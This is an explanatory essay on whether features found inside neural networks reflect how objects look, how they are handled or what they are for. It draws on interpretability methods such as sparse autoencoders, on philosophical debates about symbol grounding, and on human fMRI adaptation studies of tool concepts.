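# Whether interpretable features in neural networks are grounded in sensorimotor or functional properties

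## The question and the terms it needs

An artificial neural network turns its input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into long lists of numbers and computes its output from them. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside these networks, try to find out what the numbers represent. A common approach is to split the numbers into features, components that respond to something a person can describe, such as French text or a picture of a dog. Two things may share features because they look alike, because people mention them in the same kinds of text, or because people use them for the same purpose or handle them in the same way. Philosophers and psychologists treat this as a question about grounding, the connection between a representation and what it represents, and they disagree about what that connection consists of.

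People twist both a screwdriver and a corkscrew, but for quite different purposes, while a corkscrew and a bottle opener do much the same job with different hand movements. Caglar, Walbrin and colleagues (2025) use this example to introduce a brain-imaging study in *Object-directed action representations are componentially built in parietal cortex*. They trace the evidence behind it to work by Buxbaum and colleagues (2000) on apraxia, a disorder in which patients have trouble using familiar objects although they can still move their limbs. *Preserved Tool Knowledge in the Context of Impaired Action Knowledge* describes how neuropsychologists have given such patients sets of three objects and asked which two people handle alike and, separately, which two share a function.

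Which pair a network should treat as more alike depends on the respect in which they are compared. Wingfield and Connell (2022), in *Sensorimotor distance*, repeat the philosopher Nelson Goodman's point that any two things have endlessly many properties in common. A plum and a lawnmower, for example, both weigh less than 100 kg, less than 101 kg, and so on. The task can supply this respect. The twist matters for a robot that has to get the cork out, while the purpose probably matters more for a program that recommends kitchenware. Experiments can settle the basis on which a given network actually groups the three.

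### Directions and crowded neurons

For each input, every layer of a network computes a list of numbers that one can treat as a vector. This vector is the activation. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. When features 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \dots$, the activation is the weighted sum

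$$x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$$

where $W_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$.

A hypothetical network has four features at right angles to each other: twisting, levering, driving screws and opening bottles. The screwdriver is then twisting plus driving screws, the corkscrew is twisting plus opening bottles, and the bottle opener is levering plus opening bottles. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With every feature at strength 1, the corkscrew scores 0.5 with both the screwdriver and the bottle opener. Doubling the strength of the two movement features changes these scores to 0.8 and 0.2, respectively. But the scores would be the same if the feature shared by the screwdriver and corkscrew were "long metal shaft" instead of "twisting". A similarity score therefore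 cannot settle whether features are grounded in sensorimotor or functional properties unless we know which directions produced it.

Looking for a twisting feature in a single neuron, that is, one coordinate of the activation, often fails because neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that fires for city names, date formats and programming-language tokens. The leading explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than the activation has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network can use these extra directions to store features, but when one feature is active, its near neighbours appear slightly active as well, which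 Elhage and colleagues call interference. Interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two neighbours then rarely occur in the same input.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a small network that had two dimensions in which to represent five features of differing importance. When the features were usually present, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles to each other. At 80% sparsity it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it represented all five, as the points of a pentagon. They add that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Superposition is also distinct from polysemanticity. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats superposition as a possible cause of some polysemantic neurons and notes that,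 in the toy models, it can also produce neurons with a single meaning.

The toy picture leaves out the correlations between real features, which matter a good deal for corkscrews. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and tries to rebuild it. The input recorded only which of 10,000 frequent words occurred in a stretch of text. The directions for words that occur together ended up aligned, so that "December" helped to rebuild "Christmas", and the twelve months formed a circle. Interference between such words is useful, so training doesn't push their directions apart. Clusters by meaning appeared when the compression was strong, and returned at weaker compression when the training penalised large weights.

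This autoencoder had no access to anything except which words keep company, so company is the whole explanation of its clusters. If "corkscrew" and "bottle opener" lay close together in such a network, one could not conclude that it represented their common purpose over and above the texts about wine and beer in which both appear. (One might reply that keeping company with wine is part of what it is to be for opening wine. That is a dispute about grounding, and the geometry alone will not resolve it.)

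### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first, in the hope of pulling the crowded features apart. It takes an activation $\mathbf{x}$ of $D$ numbers, computes $M$ feature values $\mathbf{z}$, and tries to rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ from them. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a common version, which in simpler notation reads

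$$\mathbf{s} = A(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{p}) + \mathbf{q}$$

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{TopK}(\mathbf{s}))$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = B\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{r}$$

The first two lines are the encoder. It subtracts a fixed offset $\mathbf{p}$, and each row of the matrix $A$ then measures how far the remainder points in one direction. The vector $\mathbf{q}$ shifts each of the $M$ scores in $\mathbf{s}$ up or down. TopK keeps the $K$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero, with $K$ far smaller than $M$, and ReLU sets any remaining negative scores to zero. The last line is the decoder. Each column of the matrix $B$ is a direction in the original space, and the rebuilt activation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its feature value, plus the offset $\mathbf{r}$.

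Training makes the squared distance between $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and $\mathbf{x}$ small. An alternative version drops TopK and puts the demand for sparsity into the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{z}\|_1$$

The term $\|\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x}\|_2^2$ penalises differences between the reconstruction and the original activation. The term $\|\mathbf{z}\|_1$ sums the absolute feature values, so it penalises using many features or strong ones, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to trade for sparsity. Since $M$ can be larger than $D$, an SAE without a sparsity penalty could copy the activation number by number without revealing anything about it.

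Neither version includes anything about meaning, and the sparsity term pushes an SAE to merge properties that its training data seldom separate. Suppose the directions for "twisted by hand" and "has a long shaft" are at right angles, and both properties are present at strength 1. If every decoder column has length 1, two separate features give a penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$. A single merged feature that points halfway between them reconstructs the same activation at strength $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about 1.41. Under TopK, the merged feature takes one of the $K$ places instead of two. Sparsity would favor merging even if every training run found the same features.

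People then have to say what a feature is about. Peng and colleagues distinguish a feature, which is a number, from a concept, which is a quality that someone can describe in words. To find a concept that matches a feature, researchers collect the inputs on which the feature is most active, ask a person or a language model what they have in common, and check the proposed description against further inputs. If the top inputs for a feature were all about screwdrivers, corkscrews and hand drills, both "things one twists" and "hand tools with a shaft" would fit. Researchers could distinguish between these descriptions only by testing inputs that fit one but not the other, such as inputs about jar lids.

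The definition of "feature" is not fully settled. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as any function of the input, or as properties that humans understand, but leaned towards defining them as properties for which a large enough network would reliably have a dedicated neuron. They describe this definition as slightly circular and warn against committing to any definition too early. For questions about corkscrews, it is enough to define a feature as a direction or unit in the activations that responds to something a person can describe.

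### Shape, purpose and handling

At least four kinds of property could lead a network to represent two objects similarly. Surface content is what one can identify from the input alone, such as wording, topic and neighbouring words in a text, or shape and texture in an image. Sensory properties are those of the object as people perceive it, such as the coldness of a metal corkscrew. The corkscrew's shape is a sensory property, and it is also surface content for a network that takes images. A network that takes text does not receive the shape as input and can only have learned about it from what people write.

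Object function is what an object is for, and manipulation is how the hand moves when someone uses it. *The affordance-matching hypothesis* distinguishes knowing which goals one can achieve with an object from knowing which movements achieve them.

These properties are correlated because, as Caglar and colleagues point out, people design objects with a structure that allows certain actions in the service of a purpose, so things that people grasp and move alike tend to have similar shapes. How closely the properties are related varies by object. Caglar and colleagues asked 30 people to rate centrality of manipulation, which is how central the movement of use is to an object's function. Hammers, toothbrushes and forks have high centrality because few ways of moving them work, while books have low centrality because people can hold them and turn their pages in many ways and still read. For a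 second experiment, they looked for objects whose appearance does not predict how they are handled, and chose nine, including the screwdriver, the corkscrew and the bottle opener. Even for these objects, they claim only to have separated similarity in appearance from similarity in handling as far as possible.

In text, the correlation arises because people tend to mention things in the settings where they are used. Wingfield and Connell describe a measure that learns word vectors from text and rates "helicopter" and "airplane" as close because both occur near words like "pilot" and "sky". People's idea of function also partly reflects setting. In *Neural and behavioral signatures of the multidimensionality of manipulable object processing*, Almeida, Fracasso and colleagues (2023) had 60 people sort 80 objects into piles by looks, by function and by manipulation, and extracted the main dimensions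 from each kind of sorting. Other participants then named the dimensions. The labels for looks included roundness, size and metal, and those for manipulation included grip type and rotation. The labels for function included activities, such as cleaning versus construction, but also places, such as kitchen versus office. The words that occur near an object's name also reflect where it is found, so a network that matches human judgements of function may be matching location rather than use.

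### Two senses of "functional"

Using "functional" carelessly can blur these distinctions. In writing about objects, the word usually refers to purpose. But *ERP-based evidence for the independent processing of structural and functional action semantics* calls gripping a hammer a "structural" action and swinging it to drive a nail a "functional" one, so "functional" there describes a movement. In writing about networks, the word usually refers to a component's effect on later computation and the output, which is better called its network role.

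A feature's role in a network can be unrelated to any object's purpose. Peng and colleagues mention a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic found in one of its models. By manipulating it, Anthropic made a chatbot that brought the bridge into every answer. This shows the direction's role in the network, not what bridges are for. A feature might also respond to everything that opens bottles without affecting the output, or raise the probability of the word "wine" after "corkscrew" without responding to bottle openers. The inputs that activate a feature are evidence about its content, but finding its role requires changing the feature and observing the effect.

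### The Lancaster sensorimotor norms

To test whether features follow sensory or bodily properties, researchers need a measure of those properties that does not come from the network. The one they use most is *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms* (Lynott, Connell and colleagues, 2019), which contains ratings of 39,707 English words and two-word expressions, collected online from 3,500 people. Six scales cover touch, hearing, smell, taste, vision and interoception (sensations inside the body). Five cover action with the mouth and throat, the hand and arm, the foot and leg, the rest of the head, and the torso. Each word has 11 scores from 0 to 5, with an average of 18 raters for the senses and 19 for action. Raters agreed well on every scale, and vision was the strongest dimension for 57% of the words.

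The question for action reads "To what extent do you experience WORD by performing an action with the", followed by a part of the body. The answers measure how much the hand is involved, but not what it does. Twisting a corkscrew and levering off a cap both use the hand and arm, so that scale cannot record the difference, and no scale measures what a thing is for. Caglar and colleagues measured manipulation in much finer detail by having 87 people judge which of 54 filmed hand postures and movements go with each object, but they covered only 68 objects. The norms also give an ambiguous word a single profile, but the later *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* provides ratings of such words in context.

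Wingfield and Connell used the profiles to calculate distances between words. "Hyphen" and "colorfast" are only 0.002 apart, compared with an average of 0.195 over all pairs, presumably because vision dominates the experience of both. The measure does not generally capture thematic relationships, such as the one between "bee" and "honey". It still explained part of human similarity judgements that three other measures, including one learned from text, did not.

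However, text partly predicts the ratings. In *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) trained a small network to predict all 11 ratings from word vectors that other models had learned from text alone. With ratings rescaled to a 0–1 range, its mean squared error on held-out words was 0.016 to 0.017, depending on the vectors, compared with 0.028 for always guessing the average profile. Taste and smell had the lowest errors, which Gupta and colleagues read as a sign that word co-occurrence captures them well. But these two also vary least of the six senses in the norms, which makes a low error easier to achieve. If a text-trained network's features match the hand ratings, the match may come from word co-occurrence.

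## What grounding could mean for a system with no body

If word co-occurrence alone can produce features that match ratings of the hand, it is unclear what it means to call those features grounded in the hand. Researchers disagree about this at least as much as about the measurements. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, about half of whom agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Part of the dispute comes from confusing three claims about a feature: that it carries information about a sensorimotor property, that it originated in sensorimotor experience, and that a system uses it to guide action.

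### Carrying, originating and using

Suppose a feature responds to corkscrews, screwdrivers and jar lids, and further tests support the description "things one twists". The feature carries information about twisting if its activity predicts better than chance whether people twist a given object. It originated in sensorimotor experience if the network learned it from sensory or motor signals, such as camera images or the forces at a robot's wrist. A system uses it to guide action if changing the feature changes how something moves.

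"Experience" needs some care here. Everything people write about corkscrews goes back in the end to somebody's hands, so in a loose sense every feature that a network learns from text originated in sensorimotor experience, and the claim is empty. The useful version concerns the signals that reached the network itself. (People born without hands are the human test case, since their knowledge of tools cannot come from gripping them.)

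A text-only model can carry such information even though none of it originated in sensory or motor signals. Let $P$ be the property of being twisted in use, $T$ all the text that a network has received in training and as input, and $A$ its activation. The network has no other access to objects, so $P$ can affect $A$ only through $T$, and information theory then gives

$$I(P;A) \le I(P;T)$$

where $I(P;A)$ measures how much knowing the activation reduces one's uncertainty about the property. The text sets an upper limit on what the activation can carry. But that limit is zero only if the text has no statistical connection with twisting at all, and instruction manuals and complaints about broken corks have plenty.

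The inequality shows only that this is possible. As evidence that it happens, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point to colour, which no text-only model has ever sensed. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that language models' representations of colour words correspond to CIELAB, a colour space whose distances reflect how different colours look to people. Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave models some colour terms with their RGB codes, such as [255; 0; 0] for red, and asked for the codes of other terms. GPT-3, a text-only model from OpenAI, did well. Recall might explain some of this result, since many web pages list colour names with their codes. Recall explains their companion experiment less well. It used small grid worlds made of text characters, and after seeing examples of how a few direction words applied to the grids, GPT-3 could handle related words,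 even in grids the experimenters had rotated.

Where a feature comes from also does not determine how it is used. In SayCan, a robotics project that Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss, a language model splits a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps like finding the apple and picking it up, and a separate controller moves the robot. What the model learned about apples from text guides the robot's actions. Coelho Mollo and Millière also imagine the reverse case, using a "sensorigraph", an implant that records everything a person senses and does. A network learns from millions of these recordings to predict the next few seconds. Its features would come from sensory and motor signals, even though the network never moves anything.

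### A dictionary with no way out

Stevan Harnad (1990) posed the symbol grounding problem for classical AI programs, which manipulate symbols by explicit rules. In his example, as Coelho Mollo and Millière retell it, a learner who knows no language has to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads only to more characters. The learner might become very good at predicting which characters follow which without knowing that some of them are about horses. Harnad concludes that some symbols must get their meaning from something other than symbols. This meaning must also belong to the system itself. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) explains this requirement by comparison with a book, whose words have meaning only for its readers.

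Harnad's remedy was to connect symbols to two kinds of sensory representation. Iconic representations are transformed copies of the patterns that objects project onto the senses. Categorical representations keep only the features that stay constant across members of a category, so the system can tell a corkscrew from a screwdriver. He expected neural networks to be good at learning these features and proposed hybrids in which a network supplies the sensory representations and a symbolic program manipulates the symbols.

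Coelho Mollo and Millière object that the remedy only connects one representation inside the system to another. Something still has to make the sensory pattern about corkscrews, and if that is supposed to be its resemblance to them, the appeal to resemblance needs its own defence. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized in artificial agents* (2015) also concludes that none of the many proposed solutions really explains aboutness, but it contains a possible reply on Harnad's behalf, that he was concerned with the narrower matter of physical reference. For a robot that has to fetch a corkscrew, a reliable detector does seem to be most of what one could ask for. But if the detector also responds to a pig's tail, nothing in the two kinds of representation determines whether it has misidentified the tail or correctly detected a spiral.

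### Re-enactment or accompaniment

In *Perceptual symbol systems*, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou (1999) argued that thinking uses the brain's perceptual systems. When someone handles a corkscrew, sensory and motor areas of the brain become active. Attention selects part of that activity, such as the part that represents the twist, and memory stores it. Thinking about corkscrews later partly reactivates the same areas. Barsalou calls the stored parts perceptual symbols. They are modal, meaning that the systems that perceive a thing also represent it in its absence, and analogical, meaning that their structure at least roughly matches that of the original perceptual state.

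The theories Barsalou opposes use amodal symbols, which belong to a system separate from perception and don't resemble perceptual states in structure. He objects that nobody has explained how the brain translates perceptual states into such symbols or back again. One could pair the amodal symbol for "dog" with stored perceptual memories of dogs, but he argues that the memories alone would then be enough to represent dogs. One could reply that amodal symbols, unlike memories of dogs, can combine into propositions and represent abstract ideas. Barsalou accepts that any theory has to explain these abilities, and claims that re-enactments can provide them too.

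Some neural networks count as amodal by his standard. Their connections start at small random values, so the same input can end up with quite different activations after different training runs, which makes the relation between activation and percept arbitrary. He exempts networks in which the same units serve both perception and thought. He also infers that similarities between amodal symbols are unrelated to similarities between percepts, and for networks this does not follow. Suppose two training runs produce activation spaces that differ only by a rotation $Q$. Every coordinate may change, but

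$$(Q\mathbf{x}) \cdot (Q\mathbf{y}) = \mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{y}$$

so all lengths and angles stay the same, and "blue" can be closer to "green" than to "red" in both. Real training runs differ by more than a rotation, but the colour findings suggest that text-only models do keep something of this order. Their representations would then be analogical in Barsalou's sense without being modal.

If a brain scan shows activity in motor areas while someone reads "corkscrew", the concept may be re-enacted there, or the activity may merely accompany it. Mahon and Caramazza (2008) defended a version of the second view called grounding by interaction, in which concepts have their own brain areas that exchange signals with sensory and motor areas when necessary. Barsalou (2016), an opponent of the view, writes in *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends* that in Mahon's later version, processing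 always begins in the conceptual areas and may then spread to sensory and motor areas, depending on context. Mahon compares this to a clutch that lets thought run while disengaged from the body.

Brain damage is better evidence here than a scan because it can help show whether the concept depends on the motor system. *Preserved Tool Knowledge in the Context of Impaired Action Knowledge* describes AA, a 47-year-old stroke patient who was impaired at miming, imitating and performing the use of objects. He recognised and named objects about as well as healthy people did, which counts against the view that recognising a hammer requires re-enacting its use. But AA had also lost much of his conceptual knowledge of actions, so the case is compatible with a weaker theory in which only knowledge of manipulation depends on motor systems. *Time-Course of Motor Involvement in Literal and Metaphoric Action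 Sentence Processing* mentions broadly similar hybrid proposals, in which sensory and motor systems contribute to a concept only in some circumstances.

### The octopus and the postage stamp

Bender and Koller (2020) make the best-known sceptical argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They define meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. They argue that a model trained only on form has no way to learn the other side of this relation. They illustrate this with a very clever octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers in their place. They expect the octopus to fail when a castaway asks how to build a coconut catapult.

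Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, and in their version of the story the castaways might never notice the switch. This keeps the thought experiment viable, but then no behaviour could reveal that the meaning is missing. The argument also applies less widely than it once did, because it covers systems Bender and Koller describe as trained only to predict strings, whereas developers of current chatbots usually train them on human judgements too, and often on images.

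Coelho Mollo and Millière also doubt that form and meaning are so easy to separate. The verbs in "veni, vidi, vici" follow the order of the events, and people tend to put words for closely related things next to each other. Bender and Koller could reply that these patterns only show that form carries information about the world, which is different from a relation to somebody's intentions.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, answer the sceptical argument by denying that reference determines meaning. On their reading, the octopus lacks reference because it could not pick out a coconut if it saw one. But people understand "justice", which has no discernible referent, and "an aphid-sized accordion", which doesn't exist. "Morning star" and "evening star" refer to the same planet, though people once thought they were two different objects. Even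 the referents of "postage stamp" are hard to specify, because a stamp could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house, or be a pheromone that intelligent ants attach to their letters. In each case, someone would pay for the stamp and attach it to a letter to have it delivered. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the meaning of a concept lies mainly in its conceptual role, which is how it relates to other concepts, as a stamp relates to payment, letter and delivery.

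Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can reveal these roles because people's concepts helped to produce it, much as one can work out a theory of gravity from the motion of the moon. They also draw an analogy with a mathematical result from Packard and colleagues (1980), who showed that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a record of just one of them over time. Piantadosi and Hill regard text as a similarly reduced record of how people use concepts in thinking, and consider it plausible that a learner could infer some properties of the real meanings from it. The analogy does not prove this, but they think it at least shows that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner could recover from text alone.

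The stamp example applies to corkscrews because all those stamps share an object function. If conceptual role is the right account, a text-only model could represent what a corkscrew is for in much the way people do. It might represent how to manipulate one less well, since people rarely write down how far the wrist turns. That gap would be in the text, though, and a sufficiently detailed manual could fill it.

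Relations among concepts can't by themselves fix what the concepts refer to, because many different sets of things can stand in the same relations. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what distinguishes the network of concepts that fits our world from the endless number that are merely coherent. For example, if "left" and "right" were swapped everywhere, along with "clockwise" and "anticlockwise" and every other word that depends on them, the relations among the words would stay the same, but a true description of how a corkscrew turns would become false. Piantadosi and Hill allow reference as one optional part of a concept's role. They also cite Patel and Pavlick's experiments as a sign that language models already have the right relations, because a few examples are enough to align them with the world. But those examples are still needed to establish which direction is left.

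Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, treats the dispute as empirical. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, she argues that researchers should study whether a model's representations have the structure that grounding would provide, and not rely on thought experiments alone. The left–right problem limits this approach, because a correct network and a mirrored one would have the same internal structure. Her proposal still makes sense for any theory that specifies a structure to look for.

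### Reference without a body

Coelho Mollo and Millière think much of the confusion about grounding comes from using the word for five different things. Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about. Sensorimotor grounding connects it to representations of sights, sounds and movements, as "football" might be connected to kicking. Relational grounding connects words to other words, communicative grounding is the work speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing, and epistemic grounding connects words to stored information, such as a database. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding connects representations to the world, because the other four connect them to further representations, such as a mental image of a football, other words, another speaker's thoughts or database entries. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees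 on this point, although he argues that the grounding problem remains unsolved.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the journal version of their paper, gives two conditions for referential grounding. The internal state must carry information about something in the world through a suitable causal relation to it, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. Smoke carries information about fire but was not selected to do so, so smoke without fire is not an error. Neurons in the visual cortex that detect edges meet both conditions because evolution favoured them for responding to edges, so it is an error when one fires where there is no edge. This also settles the case of the pig's tail. If training selected the detector for finding corkscrews, its response to the tail is an error.

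Text-only models carry information about the world through the people who wrote the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this to how most people can think and talk about enriched uranium, although they know about it only from others. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) think a similar chain might be enough for a model's words to refer to things. People can refer to Peano, a mathematician they never met, because they belong to a community in which the name has a history of use. When a model that learns from that community's texts uses the name, it may refer to him too.

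Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for the history of selection. People rank several answers to the same prompt by standards that include truthfulness, another model learns to predict the rankings, and further training adjusts the language model to produce answers predicted to rank highly. Suppose the raters mark down an answer that tells the reader to pull out the cork without first twisting in the screw. Training then favours internal states that carry correct information about twisting, and on this account such states can refer to twisting even if the system has never twisted anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that examples in a prompt, or the prediction of legal moves in a board game, might also set a standard of the right kind.

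So a body isn't necessary for referential grounding, and they argue that it isn't sufficient either. The sensorigraph network would have as much sensorimotor grounding as anything could, but it only predicts the next part of a recording, just as a language model predicts the next part of a text. In their view, neither it nor CLIP, a network that learns to match images with their captions, has a standard of truth. Oddly, this implies that a chatbot that has never seen a corkscrew may be a better candidate for referring to one than a network that has.

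Several objections have some force. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on a summary that Coelho Mollo and Millière wrote for the *Brains Blog*, points out that engineers also tune simple feedback controllers, such as those that hold an oven at a set temperature, until they work by human standards. So either the controller represents temperature, or selection by people is not enough for representation. Coelho Mollo and Millière could probably accept that the controller represents temperature, because they think representing something requires very little, as when neurons represent edges without understanding anything about them. But *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding.

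A harder problem is that raters reward what they believe, and their beliefs are sometimes false. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that a representation can keep its function even if it is wrong most of the time, as when prey animals flee from predators that aren't there. Their point deals with occasional mistakes by raters, but it doesn't rule out that training gave the internal states the function of pleasing the raters.

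### What could count as evidence

The positions lead to different expectations of a network. Some of the results below require a network with sensors or motors.

| Position | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Harnad | A network can apply words to new objects only after it has learned to sort objects by sight | A text-trained network can do so with almost no sensory training |
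| Barsalou | The same features serve seeing or making a twist and reading "corkscrew", and removing them damages both | Removing them leaves the concept of a corkscrew intact |
| Mahon and Caramazza | Motor features become active after "corkscrew", but naming and judgements of purpose survive their removal | Naming and judgements of purpose fail without them |
| Bender and Koller | Systematic failure on requests about unfamiliar situations | Success on such requests, though only against their prediction |
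| Piantadosi and Hill | Relations among activations match those among human concepts, and the network's inferences depend on them | The network answers correctly although its activations lack these relations |
| Pavlick | Theories of grounding predict different structures, and tests tell them apart | The structures are the same whatever contact a network has had with the world |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Training for truthfulness strengthens a feature because it carries information about twisting | The information in the feature makes no difference to which answers the training rewards |

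Some evidence on Harnad's row already exists. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite Merullo and colleagues (2023), who connected a vision network to a language model through a single linear map and often got accurate captions. This suggests that the language model had already learned from text much of the structure it needed. Harnad could reply that the vision network supplied the grounding, and the experiment doesn't rule that out.

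Both Barsalou's view and that of Mahon and Caramazza imply that motor features become active, so measuring activity alone cannot show which view is right. Researchers have to remove the features and see what fails. In a text-only network, even removing them would not test re-enactment, because the network has no perception or movement to re-enact.

Measuring features could not settle Bender and Koller's central claim. They argue from what the training data contain, so they could describe any structure found in the activations as more structure in the linguistic form. Experiments similarly cannot show whether a network meets Harnad's demand for meaning that belongs to the system itself. They can find a detector and show that the network's words depend on it, but not that the detector means anything to the network. They can also map conceptual roles in detail without showing that a role amounts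 to a meaning.

Measurements of features alone cannot settle the referential account either, because on that account reference depends on a network's history. If two networks had identical weights, but one got them through training for truthfulness and the other by chance, every feature would respond the same way in both and every intervention would have the same effect. On this account, though, only the trained network could refer to anything. Researchers would also have to examine how the network was produced, for instance by comparing copies saved before and after RLHF.

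Even a network that refers to things may not refer to the things people have words for. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that the contents of such systems are partly or wholly alien, because the systems learn from different material than people do and succeed by different standards. A feature shared by the corkscrew and the screwdriver might stand for something like "tools that people write about when a thing won't budge", rather than for a twist or a shaft.

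## How the question was tested in people

Psychologists studying human concepts ran into the same difficulty of telling apart the things two tools have in common. A crayon and a pencil are both thin and oblong, people mark paper with both, and they hold both between the thumb and two fingers. If reading "crayon" makes someone quicker to recognise the word "pencil", any of these could be the reason. Myung, Blumstein and Sedivy (2006) therefore used pairs such as "typewriter" and "piano", which people operate with similar finger movements but for different purposes. People recognised a tool's name as a real word faster if the previous word named something they handle in the same way. (A typewriter and a piano also both have keys, so even this pair doesn't quite separate handling from shape.)

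Reaction times show that one concept affects another, but not whether the effect involves the brain systems that move the hand. Theories of grounding differ on this point, so researchers turned to brain imaging.

### Inferring overlap from a weaker response

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, a sign of neural activity, in blocks of tissue called voxels. A voxel is often about 3 mm across and contains a vast number of neurons. If "screwdriver" and "corkscrew" both raise the signal in a voxel, they may engage the same neurons or different neurons within it.

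fMRI adaptation is a way of telling these cases apart. It relies on the fact that neurons tend to respond less to something they have just responded to. Suppose that each word engages $n$ neurons in a voxel, that $k$ of these respond to both words, and that a neuron that has just responded does so again at a fraction $c$ of its normal strength. The response to the second word is then

$$R = (n - k) + ck = n - (1 - c)k$$

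With $n = 100$ and $c = 0.7$, the second word produces a response of 100 if the two words share no neurons, 88 if they share 40, and 70 if the second word repeats the first. Researchers infer a larger overlap from a weaker response. The idea predates brain scanners, and Krekelberg (2006) places it in a long line of experiments on perception. For example, after people look at male faces for a while, they see the next face as more female.

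Yee, Drucker and Thompson-Schill (2010) applied the method to the written names of objects. The two objects in a pair shared a function ("flashlight" and "lantern"), a shape ("marble" and "grape"), both ("pencil" and "pen") or neither ("saucer" and "needle"), and some pairs repeated a word ("drill" and "drill"). Pairs that shared both function and shape produced adaptation in the left premotor cortex, a part of the frontal lobe that helps plan movements.

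They also correlated the amount of adaptation with ratings of how similar the two objects were in function and in manipulation. Adaptation increased with similarity in function in four regions of the left hemisphere: the medial temporal lobe, the middle temporal gyrus, the premotor cortex, and the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe that helps to guide the hand. In the premotor cortex and intraparietal sulcus, adaptation also increased with similarity in manipulation, and Yee and colleagues thought that manipulation alone was probably responsible for both correlations there.

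Their interpretation is plausible because objects with similar functions are often handled alike. If adaptation $A$ in some region depends only on similarity in manipulation $M$, it will still correlate with similarity in function $F$ to the extent that $M$ and $F$ correlate with each other. In the simplest linear case,

$$r_{AF} = r_{AM}\, r_{MF}$$

so if $r_{AM}$ is 0.5 and $r_{MF}$ is 0.6, function will show a correlation of 0.3 in a region that is indifferent to it. But the same reasoning works with $M$ and $F$ swapped, so two positive correlations don't reveal which property matters.

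Yee and colleagues unexpectedly found that pairs similar in shape increased activity in the premotor cortex and the intraparietal sulcus. In the simple model above, shared neurons can only lower $R$, so something else must have caused the increase.

### Categories, pictures and hand movements

The brain may organise object knowledge by features alone, or it may also have regions dedicated to kinds of relationship between objects. A saw and an axe are taxonomically related because both are tools, while a saw and wood are thematically related because they occur in the same scene. Geng and Schnur (2016), in *Role of features and categories in the organization of object knowledge*, adapted the design of Yee and colleagues to compare the two accounts. If only features matter, both kinds of pair should cause adaptation in the left premotor cortex and the left posterior middle temporal gyrus, because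 both involve cutting. If categories also matter, taxonomic pairs should affect the anterior temporal lobes, and thematic pairs the left temporo-parietal junction.

Twenty people read 38 target words, each paired with related words, unrelated words and itself. Occasionally they had to say which of the two objects they came across more often. The planned tests deserve the most weight because the journal had accepted the plan before Geng and Schnur submitted their results. Most of these tests were negative. Neither kind of related pair produced reliable adaptation in the two regions associated with function, and none of the 20 planned correlations between ratings and brain activity was significant. The left anterior temporal lobe responded less to taxonomic pairs than to unrelated ones, but the difference was significant across participants but not across words. Geng and Schnur acknowledge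 that 38 target words were probably too few for the analysis across words. Still, most of their Bayes factors for the function regions, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect, favoured no effect.

In an exploratory search of the whole brain, activity in both precentral gyri, which include part of the premotor cortex, decreased as "function relatedness" increased. Geng and Schnur count this in favour of features. But the rating measured how likely it is that one object's purpose is to act on the other. A saw and wood score high even though people handle them differently, so the finding doesn't replicate the one about manipulation. Similarity of purpose correlated with lower activity in the right temporal pole.

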